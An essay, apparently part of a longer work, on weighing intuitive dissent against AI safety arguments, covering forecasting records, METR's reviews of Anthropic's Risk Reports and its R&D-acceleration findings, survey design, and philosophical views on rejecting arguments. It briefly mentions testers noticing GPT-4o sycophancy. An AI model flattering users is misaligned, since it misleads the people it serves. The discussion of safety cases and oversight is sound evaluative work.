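Meehl ended his 1954 book with a clinician who insists that a case is different, or says "This time I'm surer". Meehl replied that someone should find out how often the clinician is right when feeling that way. If the clinician still does worse than the actuarial table on those occasions, everyone should ignore the feeling. This standard is demanding but useful here because a dissenter can meet it without explaining anything.

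The quickest question to ask is what the dissenter has seen that the people who wrote the argument have not. The answer can be an experience rather than an objection, such as forty hours spent talking to the model or past work on the monitoring system that the safety case relies on. As with the nurses, it helps to ask about a particular occasion: when the unease began, what was on the screen, and how it differed from what the dissenter expected. A dissenter who has only read the same document as everyone else is unlikely to know a decisive fact that the argument leaves out. They may still have noticed bad reasoning, but any careful reader could spot that, so the reviewer has less reason to think that others have missed something.

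A reviewer should also ask how many similar systems or arguments the dissenter has judged, how soon they learned the results, and whether they would have found out if they had been wrong. If a company cancels a release because a tester objects, nobody learns whether the release would have gone badly, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if freed. The tester may then count every cancellation as a success. A company can reduce this problem by continuing to test the versions it withholds.

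The number of earlier false alarms matters as much as the number of successes, but people are much less likely to remember it. Suppose a tester objected to four of a company's last five bad releases and to 28 of the 35 good ones. The tester objected to 80% of each group, so an objection from this tester is no evidence that a release is bad. A colleague who objected to the same four bad releases but only two of the good ones would be well worth listening to, even though five bad releases are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely.

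Hardly anyone can answer this last question from memory, and dissenters will tend to remember their record as better than it was. Every reviewer should therefore record a verdict before each decision, even when they have no objection, and add the result later. People who write safety cases should do the same for their own conclusions, since putting an argument in writing doesn't remove the need for a track record. Grove and Meehl recommended a similar tally to clinics that wanted to check a prediction formula, and thought that a trainee or a supervised clerk could keep it.

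## Collecting judgments about AI and checking their record

Few people who doubt an argument about AI have kept the tally that Grove and Meehl recommended. Some forecasters have done much the same by publishing dated, numerical predictions, and enough of those dates have passed to show where people's intuitions about AI have been wrong.

### How forecasts about AI have scored

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened.

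Three of the questions asked how well AI models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

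| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so one surprise of that size proves little. But both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. These errors are weaker evidence against the groups than four independent errors would be, because the rapid improvement of language models probably caused all of them.

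On climate technology, the superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

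Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and both formulas do well on such questions. Expecting little change is therefore a good habit for a general forecaster, but it may explain why the superforecasters did so badly on a subject that was changing fast.

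People who study AI for a living have also made forecasts that were too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from January 14, 2026, by Cotra, who works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert. In January, the best model it had tested succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take an expert around five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

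By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by December. The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Still, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra could recognize the mistake within two months because the January forecast included percentiles, whereas a vague forecast like "AI will get much better this year" would still have seemed correct in March.

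The next tournament questions will not resolve until 2030. To build a record faster, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. Its 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy answer questions roughly every month.

### Developers' sense of their own speed

People who use AI can overestimate how much it is helping them, even though forecasters have tended to underestimate what it would soon be able to do. In early 2025, METR had sixteen experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

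The slowdown is weak evidence about today's much better tools, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions newer data on how AI accelerates developers. The gap between the developers' perceived and actual speed matters more here. Skilled people judged their own work immediately after doing it and got even the direction of AI's effect wrong. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest a reason. Developers do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never see how long the other way would have taken. Someone can use AI daily for years and form a strong impression of its effect with almost no feedback about whether that impression is right.

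### Which intuitions have lost support

The intuition with the worst record is that an AI milestone must be many years away because it seems hard. Dissenters who reject an argument about AI only because they believe the technology never advances as fast as enthusiasts predict should now abandon that reason. For example, it is a poor reason to assign a low probability to Carlsmith's first premise, that powerful systems will become feasible by 2070.

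None of this discredits the belief that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks. Some skeptics also did not base their view on slow AI progress. The superforecasters who rated Carlsmith's premises were more confident of the first one than he was. They mainly doubted that misbehaving systems would go on to disempower humanity, which no benchmark has tested.

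Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold within three years deserves credit for judging the pace of progress, but that doesn't show they know whether people will be able to control the resulting systems.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. The company focused on AI research, which it understands best. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

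METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

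Five of the 16 first chose something else. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant, and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic intended it. In its original review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

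Even fifteen clear answers would have been weak evidence. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand, so all fifteen could have ticked that box while believing the chance was 45%, which is not very low. METR treated this as a significant problem. Citing its experience with developer trials, METR also doubted that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work, especially when they have spent little time with the model.

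METR considered the other faults minor. The sample of sixteen was small. Employees learned from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees might also have felt more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of them.

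METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. The report's argument was flawed but its conclusion was probably true, so an employee could have been right to distrust the argument and still wrong about the danger.

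METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation. AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyze the results while people chose the research direction. It would not be a drop-in replacement for a researcher, but progress could still speed up enormously. This objection became more important later in the year.

### Asking without steering the answer

The first precaution is to have people judge alone, before they know what their colleagues think. Anthropic's staff answered informal Slack polls about how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji reactions and that the average answer in October 2026 was about 12 times. Anyone who opens a poll like that can see the earlier votes, so a person who had planned to answer "twice as fast" may wonder whether they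 are doing something wrong.

Independent first answers also make averaging more useful. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, because errors in different directions cancel out. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also lead everyone to the same mistake, so a reviewer should keep the answers people gave before they talked. For example, the six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each wrote down their doubts before any joint analysis.

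Neutral wording and asking one thing at a time matter for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues distinguish the probability of safety that a claim asserts from the confidence that its argument deserves. For example, a developer could claim that there is no cyber risk at all, or only that the probability of damage above some sum is no more than a stated figure, and could well have more confidence in the weaker claim. The question "How worried are you?" mixes the two. One employee may be worried because they think harm is quite likely, while another thinks harm is very unlikely but is worried because the argument for that conclusion is terrible. The first employee's answer is about what the system may do, while the second employee may have found a flaw that further work could fix.

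Answer options should be most finely divided across the probabilities that matter to the decision. METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. Free percentages preserve the most information, but few people can reliably tell 0.1% from 0.5%, so a reviewer should not read much into that difference. The options only need to separate people who think something is nearly impossible from those who think it is merely less likely than not.

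Follow-up is harder to get right. Talking to a dissenter is often the only way to turn a doubt into an objection, and the five Anthropic employees may well have misread the question. But some of the other eleven may have misread it too. If one person in five misunderstands such a question, whatever answer they give, following up with only the five would correct about one answer in the reassuring direction and leave about two mistakes among the eleven. This kind of follow-up can lower the number of worried employees but never raise it. Asking everyone the same follow-up questions would fix this, as would asking a random sample from each group if asking everyone takes too long. It also helps if the person asking has no stake in the release and the final report gives both the original and revised answers.

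Reviewers also need to find out where each judgment came from. If five testers distrust a model because they all read the same alarming transcript, their distrust rests on one observation. The GPT-4o testers who discussed sycophancy in a messaging channel might have been five independent observers, or one observer who persuaded the other four, and the published accounts do not show which. Reassurance can also have a shared source, so sixteen colleagues who use the same tools and hear the same internal presentations can all make the same mistake.

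A revised version of Anthropic's survey might put these questions to each person privately:

- How many hours have you spent using Opus 4.6, and on what kinds of work?
- What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that within three months and with modest improvements to its tools the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher here?
- If it could not, how much might it still speed up research that people direct?
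- What most influenced your answers, and did you see it yourself or hear about it?

An intuitive dissenter can answer the last question without defending a theory. They might say, "I watched it recover from a mistake that I thought would stop it." A reviewer can look up that session, even though the answer doesn't dispute any premise.

### METR's findings of November 2026

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, used a different test. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic thought self-improving AI might become a concern at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The company judged that it had not reached that point, but was less confident of this than before.

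The public version of the report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

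A reader who learns only that a value is below a threshold of two cannot tell whether it is 1.1 or 1.97. The "<50%" option in the staff survey has a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

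METR's companion report looked at how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis, a combined score from many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The team said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this.

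It is good practice to publish a range and note any disagreement, but these details are easily lost in news coverage. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with a single figure, reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

The 12-fold figure from the Slack polls describes how fast employees work rather than the overall pace of progress, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. An employee who works 12 times faster may still have to wait for a computer to finish an experiment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures could be consistent. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. For better methods alone to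 double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speedup in labor might now be about tenfold.

Ten is close to 12, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a calculation with so many adjustable assumptions could match a wide range of poll results. The early-2025 trial is a good reason to trust measured progress more than either number.

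METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. Much like a manager listening to a tester who cannot explain a doubt, readers have a conclusion from people who have seen more than they have, but cannot check the reasons.

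The questions that help in assessing a dissenter also apply to METR. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers over about eleven weeks, though it did not try the unreleased models itself. It also seems to have been surprised by its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Findings that contradict their finders' expectations deserve some extra credit. Unlike most intuitions, METR's reasons are also written down, so another group with the same access could check them.

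### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

Careful questions make a disagreement clearer without necessarily reducing it. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ and what evidence would bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute published one on AI risk in 2024, with 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

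The participants looked for cruxes, which in this study meant the questions that would have an answer by 2030 and were expected to change people's estimates the most. Neither group moved far toward the other. Even one of the best cruxes they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose some discovery by 2030 would make a skeptic ten times more worried. The skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, which covers only about a twentieth of the distance to 20%. The skeptic must also give this discovery at most a 10% chance, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.12% even if the opposite answer reduced the risk to zero. Measuring changes in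 belief in percentage points therefore makes skeptics look more stubborn than they are. On a ratio scale, the same discovery would close nearly half of the gap.

The organizers found little support for the idea that the rest of the disagreement arose because participants had not engaged with each other's arguments or had misunderstood them. They also found that different expectations about the next few years explained little, which fits the weakness of the cruxes. Different expectations about the longer run seemed more important, along with differences in general outlook. Someone who thinks that societies usually adapt to new technology will want strong evidence that AI is an exception, as will someone who thinks that more capable agents usually displace less capable ones. Either can follow every step of the other's argument without being persuaded.

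The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being was 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon something terrible could happen, or whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe, more than about whether AI is dangerous. When someone finds a catastrophe argument absurd, a reviewer should ask whether they would still find it absurd with a later date or a less extreme outcome.

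The participants' failure to agree suggests that when a disagreement survives long discussion, a reviewer should not assume that one side has failed to understand the other. It does not mean that similar discussions about a safety case would fail, especially when someone can soon run a test. The study's organizers chose people because they disagreed, and people with settled opinions are probably harder to persuade than a typical company reviewer.

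### Language models as a panel of experts

The Delphi method is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without its social pressures. Experts answer a question privately and give their reasons. A coordinator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle. A junior employee can change a director's mind this way without contradicting the director in a meeting. The method takes time, and a second panel might give a different answer.

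Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of all the experts who would estimate the probabilities in a safety case. They want outsiders to be able to reproduce the estimates, since a third party has little reason to trust a developer's private judgment. Anyone could run the same models on the same evidence and read the reasons they generated. Barrett and colleagues say the approach is worth investigating further.

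Reproducibility is an advantage, but reproducible estimates can still be inaccurate. Goldberg's equations did well only because the clinicians they imitated had some skill. If a model has no skill at judging whether monitoring will catch a new kind of cyberattack, asking it consistently will only produce the same poor estimate each time. Barrett and colleagues obtained a narrow spread of estimates from 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, but this could happen whether or not the model is skilled.

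The instances also share their training, so their answers are an extreme case of judgments from one source. Taking the median of 50 answers reduces random variation between runs but leaves any mistake the model always makes. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though they learned from much of the same text. When a developer uses its own model to judge its own safety case, any flaw in the model may also affect the judgment.

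Researchers could validate the panel most usefully by giving it the same kind of test as the 2022 forecasters. They would ask about events that happened after the models' training ended, prevent any search tool from revealing the answers, and compare the panel's scores with those of human forecasters and of the no-change and trend formulas. They would also need enough questions about AI failures, since a panel that predicts elections or prices well might not predict those failures well. Until a panel has such a record on questions like those in a safety case, its probabilities should not outweigh an informed employee's dissent.

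Such a panel could still help word a survey. Before Anthropic sends its next questionnaire, it could give a neutral version and a "rule-out" version to many instances of a model and compare the answers. If the wording changed the answers substantially, the company would have good reason to test both versions on a few employees before relying on either.

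## Rejecting an argument before finding its flaw

A dissenter may have no track record to offer and no objection after weeks of looking, and still not believe the conclusion. To many people that looks like stubbornness, since anyone who can't fault the premises or the reasoning ought to accept the result. But everyone breaks this rule sometimes. Take two equal numbers, *a* and *b*, neither of them zero:

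1. Since *a* = *b*, *a*² = *ab*.
2. Subtracting *b*² from both sides gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*².
3. Factoring gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
4. Canceling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*.
5. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1.

A student who can't find the mistake should still reject the conclusion, because they have much better reason to believe that 2 is not 1 than to trust their own algebra. (The mistake is in step 4, which divides by *a* − *b*. This is zero because *a* equals *b*.) It is much harder to say whether any conclusion about AI is this safe to reject.

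### What a valid argument rules out

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Someone who sees that an argument is valid can't consistently accept every premise and deny the conclusion. They can accept the conclusion or doubt a premise, but the argument's validity doesn't determine which they should do, or which premise they should doubt. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, points out that this applies even to premises a person already believes. Once they see what the premises imply, it may be rational to stop believing that all of them are true.

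A person can consistently doubt the conclusion of a valid argument without knowing which premise is false, but only up to a limit. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is, so the probability that it is false can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Someone who is 98% confident in each of five premises has a 2% doubt about each, or 10% in total, and must give the conclusion at least 90%. If they still find it absurd, they are being inconsistent and have to revise their view of the conclusion or of at least one premise.

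With ten premises at 90% each, the doubts total 100%, and a person can consistently be certain that the conclusion is false. A raffle with ten tickets and exactly one winner works like this. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 90% likely, and so is the same claim about each of the other tickets. Together the ten claims imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false, although nobody can say before the draw which claim is to blame. (These ratings are separate, unlike Carlsmith's conditional ones.)

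It can therefore be rational to reject a conclusion while finding every premise likely. In the raffle, though, everyone knows independently that some ticket has to win, which rules out the conclusion. A dissenter needs a similar independent reason to reject the argument's conclusion.

Few arguments about AI are strictly valid, so a dissenter can often accept every premise and still doubt the inference, for example from a model's test results to its behavior after release.

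### Moore's reply to the skeptic

The philosopher G. E. Moore is famous for rejecting arguments this way. Philosophical skeptics argue that people know nothing about the world outside their own minds. In one version, nobody can rule out that they are dreaming, and anyone who can't rule that out doesn't know that they have hands. Moore replied that he did know such things, so the skeptic had to be wrong somewhere. In response to a skeptical argument from Bertrand Russell, he said he was more certain that he knew the object before him was a pencil than he was of any of Russell's premises. He suspected one premise in particular, but his reply didn't depend on that premise being the false one.

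Kelly defends this kind of reply as a comparison of credibility. The more credible a claim is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound. For example, some metaphysicians hold theories that imply there are no tables. A follower of Moore can answer that there are tables, so such a theory is false. They can still find the theory interesting and learn from it, but they consider the question of its truth settled.

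Philosophers still disagree about this. William Lycan defends Moore against later skeptics, who he thinks misread him. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against the idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones, and Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's earlier critique of skepticism fails. Even people who accept Moore's reply can use it only when they have better grounds for denying an argument's conclusion than for believing all its premises, and being surprised by the conclusion isn't enough.

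### Dismissing arguments about controversial claims

Hardly anyone believes that there are no tables. Jeremy Fantl, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, extends the idea to claims that many people dispute. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarizes his book's argument in three steps:

- People can know that a controversial claim is true even after meeting a counterargument whose steps all seem compelling and in which they can find no flaw.
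- When people know something, they should do whatever it gives them decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should normally not drink from it.
- If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

It follows that someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy should disregard a clever argument that he acted under orders.

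People who wrongly think they know something could use this principle as an excuse to ignore evidence. Fantl replies that people can misapply any true principle. For example, food without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, and that remains true even though a cook who is mistaken about the ingredients could kill a guest by relying on it. This is a fair defense of the principle, but it does little to help a manager tell whether a dissenter knows something or only feels sure. Fantl says his book offers little help with that. He does show that someone who complains "You can't refute me, so you should be less confident" has to give some reason to think the dissenter didn't know in the first place.

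Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that people can have good reason to reject an argument even when they don't know enough to find its flaw. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* is a lightly edited version of an essay he first published in January 2013. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. This stopped when he read other fringe authors, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these convincing theories had to be false, so Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient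 history. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore new arguments, however good they sounded.

Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments in a field sound just as convincing to someone as true ones, the fact that an argument sounds convincing has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change their mind. He applies this mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise usually trusts his own reasoning.

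His solution works because ancient history has an expert consensus to defer to. Someone equally helpless about AI risk has no such consensus, since even Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed enormously. That person has no reason to treat their first reaction as the safe default, because it comes from the same mind that can't evaluate the arguments.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has described a way to limit an argument's influence without claiming it is wrong. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) compares two ways of making decisions. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several separate perspectives, some as crude as "plans like this usually go badly", and weighs the conclusions against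 each other. Each perspective's influence depends on its robustness, meaning roughly how likely it is to survive more information and better thinking.

In Karnofsky's main example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might improve the odds of people eventually colonizing space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each. They cut the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, for possible errors and for doubts about the organization. They cut the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for the speculative numbers, the organization, expert opinion and the better track record of charities like the first one. These cuts leave 1/4 of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the original vaccine estimate, which it easily could be if it includes everyone who might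 ever live in space.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts but limits the weight of the space calculation, however large its answer. The calculation is one uncertain point in favor of the space charity, and several more reliable points favor the vaccines. Cluster thinkers also tend toward what Karnofsky calls regression to normality. The stranger the actions an argument recommends, the more robust it has to be before they take it seriously.

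Karnofsky can tell someone "I see no problem with your reasoning" and still give the argument little weight, because he worries about numbers that are missing or badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, defended paying to have one's body frozen for future revival with ten propositions, each 50% to 80% likely. If the probability of one of them is really 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the answer is completely off. To change Karnofsky's mind, an argument's supporters have to reduce this uncertainty, for example by researching its numbers or by reaching the same conclusion in a quite different way.

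Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not that it leads to correct beliefs, and he says explicitly that it doesn't turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. People who cite the method against arguments about AI catastrophe often miss this. A cluster thinker may reasonably refuse to reorganize their life around Carlsmith's 5% estimate, but that doesn't justify saying the true figure is 0.001%.

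### The case against trusting the verdict

Critics of all these positions can point out that people judge large numbers badly. Scope neglect is the tendency for feelings to change very little with the size of the stakes. In a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Intuition probably handles small probabilities no better. A risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in a million may both feel like "almost certainly not", although the first is a thousand times as large. This is a problem for someone who calls an estimate of 5% absurd but would accept 0.1%, and equally for an uneasy tester who can't tell from the feeling whether a model will fail one user in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

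Karnofsky accepts part of this objection and calls sequence thinking a good antidote to scope insensitivity. But he is unsure that explicit models generally protect people from errors of intuition, because somebody still has to guess the numbers that are hardest to estimate. The space calculation, for example, relies on an intuition about the value of colonizing space, which is no easier to judge than the choice between the two charities.

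The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds absurd. It saves a lot of time because most claims that sound bizarre are false. But absurdity only reflects how far a claim departs from what a person is used to, so the heuristic becomes less reliable when the world is changing fast. Forecasters who thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was very unlikely may have relied on it too much. What sounds absurd also depends on upbringing. Alexander remarks that people who grow up in certain circles find "astrology doesn't work" a weird belief.

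A policy of rejecting unwelcome conclusions can therefore protect any prejudice. Kelly notes that people once took for granted false beliefs about the shape of the Earth and the relative intelligence of different races. Anyone who held them could have answered a critic in Moore's words. Kelly replies that common sense also has a "Hard Core" of beliefs that do not vary with time and place, such as the belief that many people have lived on the surface of the Earth. Moore's reply is much safer when used to defend such beliefs.

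Following arguments wherever they lead has also produced terrible results. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization by eight votes to one. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics commented on Alexander's essay that its supporters had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, wrote no opinion. He may have had an argument he never published, or his Catholic faith may have decided his vote. Either way, trusting his unexplained vote would have led to a better conclusion than following the majority's reasoning. This is only one case, though, and the student thought Butler was wrong about everything else.

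Perhaps the most serious objection to these policies is that they would have led people to reject true but surprising conclusions. Karnofsky, who wrote one of the best defenses of such policies, thinks he made this mistake himself. He first resisted the ideas that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones and that letting workers move between countries could bring large gains, as well as some effective altruists' views on which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. All of these seemed to him to rest on naive chains of logic, but he later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realized.

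Kelly replies that no method can lead people to the truth from every starting point. Scientists whose evidence was consistently misleading would also go further and further wrong, which nobody considers an objection to scientific method. Alexander adds that society needs both people who learn to distrust convincing arguments and people who never do. The second group are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. These replies show that resisting arguments can be a sensible general policy, but they don't help anyone tell whether a particular argument is an exception.

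### Evidence about one's own reliability

Higher-order evidence, which concerns how reliable a person's judgment is rather than the subject they are judging, could help someone decide whether to reject an argument before finding its flaw. Karnofsky imagines someone drunk who has worked out an apparently excellent reason to jump from a height. Being drunk doesn't affect whether the reason is good, but it gives the person strong grounds to doubt their assessment of it. They also can't solve the problem by lowering their confidence by whatever amount seems right, because they would choose that amount while drunk.

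The same idea explains how much a failure to find a flaw should count. Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, and nobody ever finds a flaw in a sound one. If the argument is flawed, an amateur would notice 10% of the time and an expert 80% of the time. The probability that the argument is sound then rises from 50% to only 53% if the amateur finds nothing, but to 83% if the expert finds nothing. So the better a dissenter is at finding flaws in arguments of that kind, the more it should worry them that they can't find one.

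Fantl concludes that amateurs should often reduce their confidence less than experts do. A critical review of his book, also titled *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, objects that this makes ignorance an advantage. It describes an amateur and an expert who both know something and then meet a counterargument in which neither can find a flaw. The expert gives up the belief, while the amateur, who is less surprised at finding no flaw, apparently gets to keep it. Fantl answers that amateurs who learn that an expert has also failed to find a flaw have new evidence and may lose their knowledge too. The numbers above support this answer, since the amateur should then use the expert's 83%.

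The review's other objection is harder to answer. If an amateur can easily encounter convincing but false arguments, the arguments that persuaded them of their original view may also be false. The reviewer thinks an amateur's usual protection is the belief that experts have seen the counterargument and aren't convinced. Fantl says a person may be familiar with the evidence for their own view and unfamiliar with the evidence against it. The reviewer answers that the familiar evidence may not represent the whole, and that it would then be better to suspend judgment.

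A listener who finds AI catastrophe absurd is often in this position. They know from experience how ordinary software fails and how people fix it, but they can't judge the technical claims about training and deception. If they doubt their ability to evaluate the argument for catastrophe, they should also doubt their ability to evaluate the argument that somebody will always be able to switch the system off. A user who distrusts a clean safety case may also know only the kinds of faults that users see. It then matters a lot whether specialists outside the company have read the safety case and what they thought of it.

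### Revising premises and verdicts together

When an argument conflicts with an intuition, a person may revise either the premises or the intuition. Under the method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles to fit their judgments about particular cases, and those judgments to fit the principles, until their beliefs are all consistent. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Kelly quotes, calls the method conservative because people start from their present views and make the smallest changes that best improve the fit.

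Suppose an engineer believes that nobody can reliably check a very capable AI system's aims, and that a powerful system with unchecked aims is dangerous. She also finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd. She could make her beliefs consistent by deciding that developers can check a system's aims after all. But she relied on the opposite belief last month when she told her company not to let an AI agent make payments without supervision, so she would have to withdraw that advice too. If she still thinks the advice was right, she may give up less by changing "absurd" to "unlikely".

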